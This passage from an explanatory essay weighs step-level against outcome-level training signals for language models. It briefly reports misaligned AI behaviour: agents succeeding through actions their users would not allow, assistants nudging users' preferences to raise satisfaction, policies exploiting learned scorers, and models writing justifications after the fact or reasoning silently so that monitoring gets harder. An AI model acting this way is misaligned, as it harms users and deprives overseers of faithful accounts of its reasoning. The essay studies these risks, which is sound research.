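The causes of failure differed between models, and this objection does apply to offline data. About 38% of Llama-3.2-3B's sampled responses ended without an answer in the required format, while 92% of a distilled reasoning model's greedy failures hit the length limit. Labels for mathematical correctness address neither problem. Before paying for step labels, a developer should check that wrong steps cause the model's failures.

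The argument based on compute is harder to dismiss. Fan tested a search that had access to the right answers and chose among candidate segments by running continuations from each, much as step-level methods estimate values. With two candidates and two continuations each, the search used about as much compute as 16 ordinary samples, and it scored from 9.6 points below to 2.8 points above a majority vote over those samples. With four candidates and four continuations each, the search beat the vote by 8 to 15 points on three Qwen models, but it used 2.8 to 8.3 times as much compute. Even then, for all five models, the 16 ordinary samples contained a right answer more often than the search found one.

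Building a training set requires this computation once, whereas a search repeats it for every question. Even so, a developer who needs correct solutions should probably sample whole ones first. Rollouts at single steps are worthwhile only if the model learns more from comparing sibling steps than from the additional solutions the same compute could produce.

Fan did not train any model on sibling steps, so these tests do not establish that step-level credit cannot help. The theory behind that claim concerns training that maximises the chance that a single answer is correct, which is not DPO's objective. However, step-level DPO with fixed labels also concentrates probability without limit, so it could have a similar side effect. Counting how often correct answers appear in 16 samples before and after training would show whether it does.

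Fan also concedes that online training cannot teach the model to solve problems for which it never samples a right answer. Those problems need solutions from a stronger model or an external search. Offline step pairs are one way to supply these solutions, with a correction at the exact step where the policy goes wrong.

### When the final answer is not enough

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and step feedback for other tasks. Checking the final number is a fairly complete measure for someone who needs only the number, but not for a student who needs to learn the method.

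The benefit of adding step signals to outcome labels is clearer in retrieval than in mathematics. A model can guess correctly after a useless search, and a correct answer is of limited use to someone who cannot see which sources support it. In *PRO-Step*, step verdicts raised accuracy far less than they reduced the share of correct answers that relied on a flawed earlier step.

For agents, the quality of the steps may not match the outcome, which weakens the guarantee that Fan and colleagues derived for TIPS. An agent can act sensibly throughout and fail because a website is down, or succeed by doing something its user would never have allowed.

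Uesato and colleagues describe a subtler version of the second problem. An assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction might learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, an action gets no credit for influencing their later preferences. This benefit would be lost if the step labels came from rollouts, because the nudge predicts a satisfied user and so would get a high value.

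Proofs need sound reasoning, but they don't always need step labels. A proof assistant accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so its verdict on the whole proof already accounts for each step. Informal proofs have no such checker, so their step labels have to come from a person or a capable judge, as they do in teaching and advice.

The case for step labels is strongest in tasks without a checkable answer, but rollouts, the cheapest way to make them, can't be used there because they need a known result. People can label steps instead, but only in work they understand. Uesato and colleagues mention chip layout, where it is far easier to measure power consumption and area than to say which placement decisions were good.

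### Direct methods beside reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning has largely taken over in mathematics and code, where programs can check results. Fan calls it the main way to improve the reasoning of language models, and Lambert describes current practice similarly. GRPO needs no teacher, step labels or separate value model, so it is nearly as simple to set up as direct preference training. It takes more computation, though, because it generates new answers throughout training.

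Step scorers have not become standard in reinforcement learning either. Sullivan and Koller argue that learned scorers see limited use because annotation is expensive and policies exploit the scorers. Researchers have turned instead to estimates from rollouts.

Direct preference training is still used, but in a smaller role. The Ling team used DPO for formatting, and the Bielik team used a variant mostly for style. Neither use requires judging each step of an argument. Xiong and colleagues' Step-DPO runs roughly matched GRPO, but they needed new rollouts in every round, which removes much of DPO's simplicity.

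Step-level preference training makes the most sense when developers have records of solutions or agent runs but cannot continuously generate new ones, and when they either cannot reliably check the result or care how the model reached it.

### Steps that the model does not write down

Steps can be labeled only if the model writes them out. If a model answers the shirt question with only "66", a program can still check the answer, but a judge has no steps to examine. Written steps can also mislead a judge. Uesato and colleagues caution that these steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, and Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) note in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* that a model may write them after the fact to justify its answer.

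Models now depend less on writing their steps down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The institute's tests included mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

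A capable model could do several of the shirt problem's steps at once and write only the totals. A labeller would then have fewer and larger steps to judge, and could again detect small mistakes inside them only through their effect on the answer. The results above don't mean that models have stopped writing out long solutions.

Training on judgements of a model's written reasoning may also make that reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends that developers consider how their choices affect the usefulness of written reasoning for oversight.
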